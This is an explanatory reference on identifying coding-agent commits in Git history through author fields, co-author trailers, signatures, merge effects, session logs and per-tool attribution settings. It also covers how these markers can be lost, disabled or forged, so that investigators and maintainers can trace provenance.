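# Telling agent-written from human-written changes in Git history: authorship, co-author trailers and commit signing

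## What a Git commit records, and who supplies each part

Git is a program that tracks changes to files, and most software projects use it. A repository holds a project's files and their past versions. Each saved state is a commit, and the chain of commits is the repository's history. Many teams keep their repositories on a hosting site such as GitHub, where people discuss changes before combining them.

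For most of Git's history, readers could assume that the person named on a commit had typed the change, apart from commits by a few well-known bots that updated dependencies. Coding agents have weakened that assumption. These are AI systems that edit files, run commands and can make commits in a repository. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents by mid-October 2025. Terminal agents run on the developer's own machine and use its Git settings and credentials. Cloud agents run on a provider's servers and usually deliver their work as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of commits.

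Maintainers enforcing an AI policy, researchers counting agent commits and engineers tracing a backdoor often have only the Git history as evidence. How far they can trust it depends on which program supplied each stored value and whether anything checked that value.

### The commit object

Git's documentation of its data model gives the required parts of a commit:

- the ID of a "tree", which stands for the full directory structure and the contents of every file
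- the ID of the parent commit (the first commit has no parent, and a merge has two or more)
- an author, with a time
- a committer, with a time
- a message

A commit can hold optional fields as well, and a cryptographic signature is one of them.

A commit is a snapshot of the project's files. Git computes the difference between a commit and its parent when someone asks to see it, rather than storing it. This matters for attribution because the history doesn't record keystrokes or the order of edits. If an agent writes forty lines and a developer corrects three of them before committing, Git stores the final files without recording which lines the developer changed.

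Git computes a commit's ID as a hash of the object's type and contents. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different hash. The function is SHA-1, according to jvns.ca's *Git's Core Data Model*, and its output is 40 hexadecimal digits long. Because a commit's contents include its parent's ID, changing an old commit also changes the ID of every commit that descends from it. Amending a commit creates a new commit with the same parent instead of editing the original.

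The hash protects the record against later changes, but it doesn't verify that the record was true to begin with, since Git hashes an invented author name the same way as a real one.

### One commit, line by line

Suppose that a developer, Nora Lind, asks a terminal agent to fix a login bug and commit the result. She configured Git long ago to sign her commits. The stored object might look like this (an invented example, with the signature cut short):

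```
tree 8f3c1d0a6b7e49525d1c0e9fa4b2837165cd90ee
parent 4b1e77c2d9035af86e21bb40c7f5a9d3182e604c
author Nora Lind <nora@example.com> 1780427825 +0200
committer Nora Lind <nora@example.com> 1780427825 +0200
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE-----
 U1NIU0lHAAAAAQAAADMAAAALc3NoLWVkMjU1MTkAAAAg...
 -----END SSH SIGNATURE-----

Reject expired tokens at login

The session check compared expiry times in local time.
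Compare them in UTC and add a test for the boundary.

Co-authored-by: ExampleAgent <agent@example.org>
```

Robbes and colleagues note that agents most often commit by running Git through their shell tool, as a developer would from a terminal. This explains most of what the commit object contains.

Git computed the **tree** value from the files the agent had staged for the commit, so it is a reliable record of what those files contained.

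**parent.** Git took the ID of the commit that Nora's branch pointed to at that moment.

Git filled in the **author** field automatically. It looks first for environment variables such as GIT_AUTHOR_NAME and GIT_AUTHOR_EMAIL, which the manual text in Git's *Merge branch 'bc/author-committer-doc'* lists. If they are missing, it uses the user.name and user.email settings. Nora entered those settings once, and the agent's shell inherited them. Nothing checked them. That manual text, as posted to the Git mailing list (2019), states that personal names are a convention Git does not enforce and that the name has no effect on authentication. The agent could have set the variables to its own name, and a colleague could have put Nora's name on a commit she never saw.

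The number after the address is a time in seconds since the start of 1970, and a time-zone offset follows it. Together they give a local time of 21:17 on 2 June 2026. Git took the time from the laptop's clock, though another variable, GIT_AUTHOR_DATE, can override it.

**committer.** Git fills this field from the same source as the author field, but uses a separate set of variables. In the usual reading, the author created the content and the committer put it into the repository. Foundjem, Constantinou and colleagues also give this reading in *A mixed-methods analysis of micro-collaborative coding practices in OpenStack*. In this case the agent did both, but its name appears in neither field.

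A signing program produced the **gpgsig** block with a private key on Nora's machine. It is the only value here that an outsider can test against something outside the commit. A successful test shows that someone or something used the key, but not that it was Nora herself.

**The message.** The agent wrote it. Agents often compose their own commit messages, and Git accepts any text.

**Co-authored-by.** The agent also added this line, which is the only sign of an agent in the commit object. Without it, the object would look like an ordinary commit by Nora Lind. The rest of this reference uses "agent marker" for any explicit sign of an agent (a trailer, a bot account as author, a telltale phrase or name suffix) and "unmarked commit" for a commit without one.

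Once the commit reaches GitHub, the site shows it next to Nora's profile picture without verifying that she made it. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* explains that the site compares the email address in the commit header with the addresses on its accounts and links the commit to the matching account. Anybody who configures Git with nora@example.com gets the same picture. GitHub adds that such a link gives the other user no access to the repository, but the link still doesn't show who wrote the commit. Git also has no field for the credentials used to send the commit to the site, as Git's FAQ implies when it warns that user.name plays no part in authenticating to a remote service.

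### Trailers

A trailer is a line of the form "Key: value" at the end of a commit message, and Git stores it as part of that message. A person, an agent, a script or Git itself can add one.

Git's rules for parsing trailers are strict, and they can make a count of agent commits inaccurate. According to Git's manual for trailers, the trailers must be in a group of lines at the very end of the message, with a blank line before it. Either every line in the group must be a trailer, or at least a quarter must be, including at least one that Git generated or the user configured. The key cannot contain spaces. A long value can continue on further lines if they are indented.

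An agent might end its messages with two adjacent lines, a plain "Made with ExampleAgent" and then a Co-authored-by trailer. This group fails the first rule because not every line is a trailer, and it fails the second unless someone has configured Co-authored-by as a known key. If both rules fail, Git's parser finds no trailers there. A plain text search would find the Co-authored-by line, but it would also match a message that only quotes somebody else's trailer. Robbes and colleagues also saw agents depart from the usual capitalization. A careful count therefore requires using both methods, ignoring case, and checking the commits where the results differ.

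The Co-authored-by trailer is older than coding agents. It was introduced to credit people who wrote a commit together, because Git allows only one author per commit. Foundjem and colleagues found the Debian community raising the issue in November 2007 and Eclipse developers asking for multiple author values in March 2012. Pair-programming tools of the time worked around this by entering one partner as author and the other as committer. Findmypast, a company whose developers had used several of these tools, says they could credit only two people and that rewriting the history could lose the second name.

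On 29 January 2018, GitHub announced support for commits with several authors in *Commit together with co-authors*. Developers would add one Co-authored-by line per collaborator at the end of the commit message, and every author would get credit in the pull request and on their contribution graph. OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, recommends the same trailer. The Git project defines the trailer more narrowly in its contributor guide, *Submitting Patches*, where it means that people exchanged drafts of a patch before submitting it.

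Co-author trailers were already a poor record of collaboration between humans before agents began using them. Foundjem and colleagues examined about a million commits and 631,000 code-review records from 1,804 OpenStack repositories, covering nine years, and found that the large majority of changes that several people had worked on carried no co-author trailer. People forgot to add one, did not bother, or did not think the help amounted to authorship.

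An unofficial Apache Software Foundation draft, *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, points out that only natural persons can be authors under US law. It still accepts an AI system in a Co-authored-by line, as a record of where the code came from and not as a legal claim.

According to GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors or on behalf of an organization*, a Co-authored-by line needs only a name and an email address, though the address must belong to a GitHub account for the commit to count as a contribution. The same page describes another trailer, on-behalf-of, which credits an organization and has conditions that Co-authored-by does not. The committer must sign the commit, belong to the organization, and have an email address in a domain that the organization has verified.

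Signed-off-by has a different job. A contributor who adds it certifies the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a short legal text that *Submitting Patches* prints in full. The contributor states that one of these is true:

- they created the contribution in whole or in part and have the right to submit it under the project's licence
- it builds on earlier work under a suitable licence, and they have the right to pass it on
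- someone else who certified one of these things gave it to them, and they have not modified it

They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution indefinitely. The practice came from the Linux kernel, and its exact meaning varies by project.

The Signed-off-by trailer records who takes responsibility for the right to submit the code, not who typed it, and one of the certificate's options plainly covers code that somebody else wrote. People disagree about whether a person can honestly give that assurance for agent output. The Git project thinks it "not yet clear" that a contributor can satisfy the certificate for a large amount of AI-generated content, while the Linux kernel project asks contributors to disclose such help in a separate Assisted-by trailer. Git adds the Signed-off-by line automatically if the commit command includes the option -s. An agent can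 run that command as easily as Nora can, which would put her name to a certificate she may not have had in mind.

### What merging does to the evidence

Few changes go straight to a project's main branch. A contributor puts commits on a side branch and opens a pull request, reviewers comment, the contributor or an agent adds commits in response, and someone with write access merges the result. The hosting site stores the discussion. Git has no object for a pull request, so a plain copy of the repository may contain none of that discussion.

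GitHub offers three ways to merge, which GitHub's *Pull request merges* compares, and they differ a great deal in what they leave behind. Take a branch with three commits:

- Commit A: Nora wrote it by hand and signed it.
- Commit B: the terminal agent's login fix from above, under Nora's name, with the Co-authored-by trailer and her key's signature.
- Commit C: a cloud agent made it in reply to a reviewer. The author is a bot account (an account that belongs to a program), and the provider signed it.

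Tom Reyes, a maintainer, presses the button.

| | Merge commit | Rebase and merge | Squash and merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the main branch | A, B and C as they were, plus a merge commit | Three new commits with new IDs | One new commit |
| Authors | Nora, Nora, the bot | Nora, Nora, the bot | One author field for all three |
| Committers | Unchanged on A, B and C | Rewritten | New |
| Trailer from B | Still on B | Still on B's copy | Depends on the merge message |
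| Original signatures | Intact | Lost | Lost |

An ordinary merge helps an investigator because it adds the original commit objects to the main branch unchanged. It also creates an extra commit that marks the point where Tom merged them.

A rebase replays each commit on top of the main branch. The parent changes, and GitHub always updates the committer information, so every copy is a new object with a new ID. According to a summary of Schreiber's *Rebase and merge pull requests*, GitHub's announcement of the feature, the original authorship stays and the committer becomes the user who performs the merge. The old signatures cannot carry over because the contents they covered have changed. GitHub could in principle sign the copies, but it doesn't hold the committers' private keys, and it declines to sign as a system user because it did not truly create the commits. On such a branch, a missing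 signature is therefore evidence only of how the commits were merged.

Squashing loses the most information of the three. According to GitHub's documentation, this includes information about who authored the squashed commits. The new commit has a single author field, which normally names whoever opened the pull request. Here that is Nora, so the field no longer names the bot. Depending on the repository's settings, GitHub's default message may contain the pull request's title, its description or details of the commits, and Tom can edit it before he confirms. If he deletes the last line, he removes the agent's trailer, which can hide the agent's work. If he keeps it, the trailer is attached to a commit that also contains A, so work that Nora typed herself can look like the agent's.

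Developers can do much of this on their own machines before anyone else sees a commit. *Submitting Patches* encourages contributors to rewrite their branch so that it reads as though they had never made a mistake. According to Git's manual, the `--reset-author` option of `git commit` transfers authorship of an amended commit to the committer. Nora could use it to list herself as the author of the bot's commit C. Git logs such steps locally in a reflog, but it does not share reflogs with other copies of the repository.

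### What an investigator wants to know

"Who made this change?" can mean at least three things. It can mean whether a person, an agent, or both produced the lines. It can mean whose credentials somebody used to sign the commit or send it to the site, which is what a security team asks after a break-in. Or it can mean which person is responsible for the change, which is usually what a maintainer or a lawyer cares about.

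An agent wrote the lines of the login fix, but the commit used Nora's credentials. Nora is responsible for the result because she asked for it and let it go out under her name. Commit C used the provider's credentials. The person responsible for it could be Nora, who opened the pull request, or Tom, who accepted it, and Git has no field that records which.

Each kind of evidence helps answer one of these questions and misleads on the others. A signature shows whose credentials were used, and a sign-off shows who took responsibility for the change. Only the agent markers indicate where the lines came from, and an agent or its user can leave them out. Readers often take a valid signature from a known developer as proof that the developer wrote the code, but a terminal agent on the same laptop could have triggered the same signature.

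Precision and recall measure how well a marker identifies agent-written commits. Precision is the share of commits labelled "agent" that are agent-written, and recall is the share of agent-written commits that get the label.

Suppose agents wrote 80 of a repository's 200 commits. A search for markers flags 50 commits, of which 48 are by agents and two are human commits that picked up a stray trailer. Precision is 48/50, or 96%, and recall is 48/80, or 60%. A reader who sees a marker can be fairly confident that an agent wrote the commit. A missing marker is weaker evidence of human authorship, because agents wrote 32 of the 150 unmarked commits, about 21%.

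That 21% rises as agents write a larger share of the commits, even if they mark their work just as often. In a second repository of the same size, agents wrote 160 commits and the search flags 100, 96 of them correctly, so precision is again 96% and recall 60%. But 64 of the 100 unmarked commits are now agent-written, so assuming that an unmarked commit is human-written would be wrong more often than right.

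Precision is comparatively easy to estimate, because a researcher can examine a sample of flagged commits. Recall is much harder, because it requires a count of all agent-written commits, including those without a marker, and the history doesn't contain that count. Robbes and colleagues found a similar problem at the project level. More than 40% of the projects in which they found some trace of a coding agent, such as a configuration file, had no marker on any commit. The developers may have used agents and committed the results by hand, or switched the trailer off. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that the developers may also have set up an agent and then not used it.

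## GitHub Copilot's cloud agent: a bot account as author

GitHub's cloud agent commits as Copilot and lists the person who gave it the task as co-author. Nora's terminal agent did the reverse when it fixed the login bug, committing under her name and adding itself in a trailer. GitHub uses the name Copilot for several products, including code completion in an editor, which usually leaves no trace in a commit. The cloud agent works by itself on GitHub's servers. GitHub still called it the "coding agent" in March 2026, so older material uses that name.

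### From an issue to a merged commit

Suppose Nora's team maintains a billing program whose nightly export to the accounting system crashes on invoices with no line items. A colleague reports the crash in a GitHub issue, and Nora assigns the issue to Copilot, which starts a session. GitHub runs the agent in a temporary, firewalled environment, where it can create a branch, write code, run the project's tests before pushing anything, and open a pull request.

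Nora can follow the session and send further prompts while it runs. Halfway through, she writes that loading the line items is slow and that the agent should look at the invoice total instead. The agent acts on her message after it finishes its current tool call, meaning a single action such as reading a file or running a command. It then commits the change and opens a pull request, and Tom merges it with an ordinary merge commit. Git would display the agent's commit roughly like this (an invented example, with the bot's address and the link left out):

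```
commit 5c2e91d
Author: copilot-swe-agent[bot] <...>

    Skip empty invoices in the accounting export

    Agent-Logs-Url: <link to the session log>
    Co-authored-by: Nora Lind <nora@example.com>
```

According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the cloud agent's commits have Copilot as author, the person who started the task as co-author, and a link to the session log. They are also signed and appear as "Verified" on GitHub.

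The Co-authored-by line has the same form as the one on the login fix, but it names the human, so a search of trailers for agent names would miss this commit. A script that counts co-authors as programmers would credit Nora with code she didn't type. The line is still useful because it records who started the task.

An investigator can't count on finding a Co-authored-by trailer, though. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85.2% of a sample of Copilot's commits had one. The commits came from the main branches of open-source projects between June 2025 and August 2026. The data included squash merges, which may have removed some of the trailers.

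### What the session log holds

GitHub added the Agent-Logs-Url trailer in March 2026. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* describes it as a permanent link for use in code review and audits. Git stores only the link, while the log stays on GitHub, so a copy of the repository on another site includes the link but not the log.

The log contains the prompts, the agent's responses, its file changes, and the tools it used to explore the repository, make the change and test it. It also contains what GitHub calls Copilot's internal reasoning. The tool calls are good evidence of what the agent did. The reasoning is text the model generated as it worked, and is weaker evidence of why the code turned out as it did.

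Besides following the link, a reader can open the log from the agents panel on GitHub or from several code editors. The terminal command `gh agent-task view` takes a pull request number and prints the log if the user adds `--log`. Since June 2026, Copilot Chat has been able to fetch the log for a pull request and answer questions about it, according to GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026). Its answers are a model's summaries, so an investigator should check them against the log.

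By default, anyone with access to the repository can view a cloud session, which would include outsiders if the repository is public. Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, saves its sessions on the developer's own machine. By default it also copies them to the developer's GitHub account, though a company must first allow this for accounts on its plan. The copies are private unless the developer shares them, and the developer can delete them. Allowing the copying doesn't give a company's administrators access to the copies.

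Users can archive a cloud session but cannot delete it. How long GitHub keeps the log is less certain. *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, 2025), a post by a Microsoft employee, gives the period as "the life of the account". The post appeared four months before the trailer did and does not specify whether "the account" is the developer's or the organization's. If the account is the developer's, the link could stop working after the developer closes it.

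In July 2026, GitHub began letting enterprises that manage their employees' GitHub accounts keep their own copy of Copilot session records. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feed of prompts, responses and tool calls, from both local and cloud sessions, that a company can send to its own monitoring system. The same customers can request records through an API, but only for the previous 48 hours. A company that finds a bug months later must therefore rely on the log that GitHub holds unless it set up the feed beforehand.

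GitHub described the author, co-author and log link the same way in May and late November 2026. By November, however, a developer could start a session in a cloud sandbox, steer it from a phone and finish it in Copilot CLI on a laptop. GitHub's description of the author field covers commits "from Copilot cloud agent", so it may not cover commits made after a session moves to a developer's terminal.

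### Other agents with their own accounts

Devin, Google's Jules and Cursor's agent can also commit from their own accounts. Horikawa and colleagues identified agents by their exact GitHub accounts. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) also uses the names that Copilot and Cursor put in the commit. Robbes and colleagues list search strings and the agents' branch prefixes.

| Agent | GitHub account | Text to look for in the commit | Branch prefix |
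|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | `Copilot` | `copilot-swe-agent[bot]` | `copilot/` |
| Cursor | `cursoragent` | `Cursor Agent`, `cursoragent@cursor.com` | `cursor/` |
| Devin | `devin-ai-integration[bot]` | `devin-ai-integration` | `devin/` |
| Google Jules | `google-labs-jules[bot]` | `google-labs-jules` | `jules/` |

GitHub's API can return a different account name from the one recorded in the commit. For Copilot, the API returns `Copilot`, while a clone of the repository shows `copilot-swe-agent[bot]`. A script that looks for API accounts ending in "[bot]" will therefore find Devin and Jules but miss Copilot and Cursor. In Git searches, an unescaped `[bot]` matches a single letter b, o or t, so the working form is `git log --author='copilot-swe-agent\[bot\]'`.

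The number of Cursor commits found depends heavily on the search. Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub in October 2025 and got about 40,700 matches for `cursoragent@cursor.com` as author or co-author. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, reported no Cursor commits in a collection of public repositories from the same month. They attribute this to squash merges that removed the agent's name. That probably explains some of the difference, but a count of zero suggests that their search also missed the account.

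Cursor keeps transcripts of its cloud sessions and snapshots of the machines that ran them on its own servers. According to Cursor's *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, users could archive these sessions but not delete them themselves, and the company had not yet set explicit retention limits.

Help Net Security's *GitHub enables multi-agent AI coding inside repository workflows* reported that Claude and Codex can also run agent sessions on GitHub, so the author field still needs checking.

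### Why the account is a clear marker, and when it fails

An account in the author field is the clearest of the common agent markers. The provider's software fills it in, so it doesn't depend on a setting on the developer's machine. Trailers often depend on such a setting. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code's users can replace its attribution with any text and that Cursor's users can turn its trailer off. The author field also has a fixed place in the commit, which avoids the parsing problems of trailers, and it survives an ordinary merge or a rebase.

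Khosravani and Mockus checked samples of their matches by hand, and every exact match on a bot account was correct. The samples were small, with a target of 8 or 30 commits for each agent in each snapshot. The check also wasn't meant to catch impostors. The labellers had the commit message and the project's address, so a careful forgery would have looked genuine to them.

Forging the bot's name is easy, because Git accepts any author string. A developer could configure the bot's name and address to blame a mistake on Copilot, or an intruder could do it to make a malicious change look routine. GitHub would then link the commit to the bot's account, so checking the account instead of the name doesn't catch the forgery. The forged commit would lack the "Verified" signature that the cloud agent's commits carry, and GitHub's record of who pushed it would show a different account. A forger can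 also copy an Agent-Logs-Url line from a real commit, but the file changes in the linked session log won't match the forged ones.

People also add their own commits to an agent's branch. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* covers 4,339 pull requests in which developers did this after the agent's first submission. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports that only 51.8% of merged Copilot pull requests consisted entirely of commits with an agent marker. Labelling everything on a `copilot/` branch as agent-written would therefore mislabel many commits. The author of each commit is a better guide, although a terminal agent could have written a developer's commit on that branch without leaving a marker.

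Amending a commit causes a less visible error, because Git keeps the original author and changes only the committer. If Nora downloaded Copilot's commit, rewrote half of it and pushed the result, the author would still be Copilot. But the committer field would name her, and the original signature would be gone. An investigator could compare the commit with the file changes in the session log to see which parts she rewrote.

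A squash merge can credit a bot's work to the person who opened the pull request, as with commit C in the earlier example. If Copilot opened the pull request, the squashed commit has Copilot as author even for lines that Nora added to the branch. You can spot both errors on the pull request's page, which still lists the original commits with their authors and the name of the branch. GitHub also keeps those commits under a separate reference, such as `refs/pull/412/head` for pull request 412. An ordinary clone doesn't download this reference, but anyone who can read the repository can fetch it.

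Finally, the log may be unavailable because an outside investigator has a copy of a private repository but no access to it on GitHub, or because the developer deleted the local session that produced the work. If the company had set up the feed, its monitoring system should have a copy. A local session may also still exist on either the laptop or GitHub, because deleting the files on the laptop doesn't delete the copy on GitHub. Without any of these copies, the issue and the pull request's discussion may still show what somebody asked for, and the co-author trailer names a person to ask.

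### Tracing a faulty line

In October, the accounting department notices that some invoices are missing from the export, all for customers who had a 100% discount. An engineer finds the cause on line 88 of `billing/export.py`, which skips every invoice whose total is zero. The team wanted to skip invoices with no line items, but a fully discounted invoice has line items and still belongs in the accounts.

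The engineer runs `git blame`, which shows the last commit that changed each line:

```
git blame -L 88,88 billing/export.py
```

The result is a September commit in which Tom only changed the file's indentation. This is a common problem with the command. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) points out that it reports the last commit to change a line and sometimes picks the wrong one. The paper's line tracking used the options `-M` and `-C`, which look for moved or copied lines. In this case, `-w` is enough because it ignores changes in spacing, and the command then returns 5c2e91d, the commit from Copilot.

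Next, the engineer checks that the commit is genuine. GitHub displays it as "Verified", and the pull request lists the same commit with the same author. Tom used an ordinary merge, so the main branch contains the original commit. If he had squashed the branch, the engineer would have needed the pull request to find which commit introduced the line.

`git show 5c2e91d` prints the full commit message, with Nora as co-author and the link to the log. The log begins with the issue, a request to fix a problem with invoices that had no line items. The agent's first version checked for missing line items. Nora then sent a message about using the total, and the agent replaced the condition. It ran the tests again and they passed, because none of them included a fully discounted invoice.

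The agent wrote the faulty line, Nora proposed the condition in it, and Tom merged the pull request. The engineer would have known from the commit alone that Nora assigned the task, but not that the mistake began with her prompt.

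## Claude Code and other terminal agents: the developer's name and an optional trailer

The next day, Nora starts Claude Code, Anthropic's terminal agent, to correct line 88. She asks it to skip only invoices that have no line items and to commit the result. Language models wrote both the faulty line and the correction, but Claude Code commits the correction under Nora's name, whereas Copilot committed the faulty line from its own account.

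### From a request to a commit

Claude Code needs no special connection to Git. DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control*, a guide from a company that sells deployment software, explains that the agent runs the copy of Git already on the machine. Its commands follow the developer's Git configuration and hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at fixed points, such as just before it creates a commit. Nora's request leads to roughly these steps:

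1. The agent edits `billing/export.py`, adds a test for a fully discounted invoice and runs the tests.
2. It runs `git status` and `git diff` to see what has changed, then `git add` to stage the files.
3. It writes a commit message. Unless a setting prevents it, the message ends with a co-author trailer.
4. It runs `git commit`, and Git fills in Nora's name and email address from her settings.
5. Git runs any hooks, which can change the message or stop the commit, and signs the result with Nora's key.
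6. If she asked for it, the agent runs `git push`, which sends the commit to GitHub with the credentials stored on her laptop.

Git does the same work whether Nora or the agent enters these commands. The result might look like this (an invented example):

```
commit 7d40b1e
Author: Nora Lind <nora@example.com>

    Include fully discounted invoices in the export

    Skip an invoice only if it has no line items, and add a
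    test for a 100% discount.

    Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

Step 2 can mix a person's work with the agent's, because `git add billing/export.py` stages every change in that file. If Nora had already renamed a variable there by hand without committing it, her edit would go into the same commit as the agent's, and the trailer would apply to both.

Terminal agents commonly inherit the developer's Git identity. In *Agent Identity for Git Commits*, Poehnelt describes this for agents built on Gemini and Claude, and objects that it makes human and agent commits hard to tell apart and complicates access control.

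Some developers therefore give the agent its own name. In *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, Tietze (2025) uses Claude Code's settings file to set Git's author and committer variables to "Claude Code" and `noreply@anthropic.com`, and to turn off the co-author trailer. The variables exist only in the agent's environment, so a commit that Nora makes in another terminal window would still carry her own name. Unlike the default, this setup separates the commits the agent ran from those she ran. But a search of trailers alone would find none of the agent's commits, and nothing in those commits names the person who asked for the work.

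### Claude Code's trailer and its setting

Claude Code's trailer changes with the model. In November 2026, VelvetShark, a developer's blog, gave "Claude Opus 5.5" as the current example and said the name might also be Claude Fable 5.2 or another model, depending on which one made the commit. If Nora switched models midway, the trailer would presumably name only the one in use when the agent committed.

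An unofficial settings reference by brewpirate shows a longer default from the time of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It starts with the line "Generated with Claude Code", with a robot emoji and a link, followed by a blank line and the co-author trailer with the address `noreply@anthropic.com`. The blank line lets Git's parser recognize the trailer.

Older commits may name only "Claude", without a model. The address is therefore a better search term than the name.

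A developer can change or remove all of this. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* lists a key called `attribution`, with separate texts for commits and pull requests. Setting both to empty strings removes them:

```
{
  "attribution": {
    "commit": "",
    "pr": ""
  }
}
```

VelvetShark and DeployHQ give a shorter form for current versions, `"attribution": false`. An older key, `includeCoAuthoredBy`, still appears in settings files, including the one Tietze published, but brewpirate's reference marks it as deprecated.

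The key can also hold any other text. Anthropic's example has a "Generated with Claude Code" line for commits but no co-author trailer, so a trailer search would miss the agent markers in a project that copied it. brewpirate's example credits "AI" at `ai@example.com`, which a search for Claude or Anthropic would also miss.

Whether an investigator can discover such a setting depends on where the developer put it. Anthropic describes several places, and the higher ones in this table override the lower ones:

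| Where the setting is | Whom it affects | Does it appear in the repository? |
|---|---|---|
| Managed settings from an employer | Everyone on the machine | No |
| Command-line arguments | One session | No |
| `.claude/settings.local.json` | One developer, in this repository | No, Git ignores the file |
| `.claude/settings.json` | Everyone who works on the repository | Yes |
| Settings in the user's home directory | One developer, in every project | No |

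Of Claude Code's settings files, only the shared project file is normally part of the Git history. An investigator can read its past versions with `git log -p -- .claude/settings.json`. If the team set `attribution` to empty strings there in May, the markers would stop in May even if the team used the agent as much as before. Finding no such change proves little, because a developer could have turned the trailer off in their local settings file.

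An employer could also use managed settings to require the trailer for everyone, and the developers' own settings files couldn't override it. But the setting governs only the text that Claude Code supplies. A hook on Nora's laptop could still delete the trailer before Git stored the message, or Nora could remove it afterwards by amending the commit.

Source code leaked in March 2026 showed that Claude Code had a mode that omitted attribution when Anthropic's own staff worked in public repositories.

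Some Claude Code commits contain a link to the session as well as the trailer. According to Anthropic's release notes, the program adds this link to commits and pull requests from web sessions and from Remote Control, a feature for steering a local session from another device. The link resembles the one in Copilot's commits, but users can turn it off with the `attribution.sessionUrl` setting.

### Cursor, Codex and Aider

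Other terminal agents have different defaults, so the same developer doing the same work could leave a trailer, a changed name or nothing, depending on the agent.

| Agent on the developer's machine | Author name | Marker by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The developer's | Co-author trailer naming the model |
| Cursor, in its editor or the terminal | The developer's | "Made with Cursor" line |
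| Codex command-line tool | The developer's | None in OpenAI's May 2026 sample |
| Aider | The developer's, with "(aider)" added | The added "(aider)" |

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that is also available as a terminal program. According to Cursor's documentation as of August 2026, the terminal program adds a "Made with Cursor" trailer to the agent's commits by default. Users can turn this off with a setting whose full name, according to an older version of the page, is `attribution.attributeCommitsToAgent`.

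A support reply in the forum thread *Fix auto commit ammend of cursor to match Linux kernel recommendations* writes the line differently, as `Made-with: Cursor`. Git can parse only this hyphenated form as a trailer. To find both forms, a case-insensitive Git search can use the pattern `made.with:* cursor`, because the dot matches a space or a hyphen and `:*` makes the colon optional.

According to a support reply in *Attribution settings not working*, Cursor's editor and terminal program have separate settings for turning off the marker. The reply also mentions a known bug that keeps the marker on, whatever the user chooses, when Cursor's agent runs in JetBrains or Zed editors.

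In June 2026, another user who had switched off both commit and pull-request attribution still found commits with `cursoragent` as the author. The reply in *Commit attribution opt-out ignored* was that these came from Cursor's cloud agents, which always commit under their own identity and add the user as co-author. The user's setting covered only agents on the local machine. A repository can therefore contain marked Cursor commits next to unmarked ones that the same person made with the same product, so an investigator can't use the marked commits as evidence that the developer also disclosed agent work done locally.

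The program can add the line without involving the model. In *Cursor CLI ignores attribution config settings*, a user reported that the terminal program kept adding a footer to commits while the agent seemed to act as though it hadn't. This is one user's account of one version, but it is a reason not to rely only on the agent's answer about what it put in a commit.

The command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, leaves the weakest trace of the four. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, as of May 2026, describes a co-author trailer reading `Codex <noreply@openai.com>`. The trailer takes effect only if the user enables a feature called `codex_git_commit`, which the sample lists as off. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, from a month earlier, suggests that the trailer is on by default, since its entry for the trailer setting tells users to enter an empty string to "disable automatic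 attribution". The sample is more recent and more specific.

Users' experience fits the sample better. *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a study of AI-assisted contributions. Claude's commits often had a trailer, and Devin's and Copilot's were recognizable from the author's name or address, but the Codex commits appeared to have no identifying mark. Tietze (2026), in *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail*, also treats the user's own identity as the default and shows how to replace it with `Codex <codex@openai.com>`. That address differs from the one in OpenAI's trailer, so a search for Codex commits should include both.

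Codex users who enable the trailer can put any name in it. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends using the setting to credit Codex, so that a team could, for example, require two human approvals for Codex's changes. But OpenAI's sample uses "Jane Doe", with a matching email address. A developer who followed it would produce agent commits that look like the work of two people.

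Aider, an open-source terminal agent, takes the approach most useful to an investigator. According to Aider's *Git integration*, as of November 2026, the agent commits automatically after each edit and adds "(aider)" to the author and committer names. Nora's commits would then list `Nora Lind (aider)` as the author.

Before Aider edits a file that already contains uncommitted changes, it commits those changes separately. It adds "(aider)" only to the committer's name on that commit, because the agent ran the commit but didn't write its contents. Nora's renamed variable would end up in one commit and the agent's correction in the next. Git's author and committer fields were designed to record this difference, and any copy of the repository preserves it.

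Aider's `(aider)` suffix changes the name but not the email address, so a script that groups authors by address will merge `Nora Lind` with `Nora Lind (aider)`. A squash merge can discard the suffix along with the original author field. Users can also disable the suffix with `--no-attribute-author` and `--no-attribute-committer`, or replace it with a co-author trailer. By default, Aider tells Git to skip the hooks that check a commit, so a hook that enforces a company's own marking rule won't run.

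### What the trailer leaves out

Whether a commit carries the trailer depends mainly on who ran the commit, although "co-authored by" suggests that Claude wrote some of the code. VelvetShark describes Claude Code adding itself to every commit it helps to make, and it often helps by committing finished work. Nora could spend a day writing code by hand, type "commit this", and get the same trailer as on the export fix.

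The opposite case probably matters more for counting agent work. Nora has Claude Code write a whole feature, reads it in her editor and then runs `git commit` herself. Claude Code doesn't write the commit message, so it can't add a trailer, and the commit looks hand-written.

The table below shows the four combinations with each program's default markers. For Aider, the third row applies only if Nora has turned off automatic commits.

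| Who wrote the lines | Who ran the commit | Claude Code | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent | Trailer | "(aider)" on author and committer |
| Nora | The agent | Trailer | "(aider)" on committer only |
| The agent | Nora | No marker | No marker |
| Nora | Nora | No marker | No marker |

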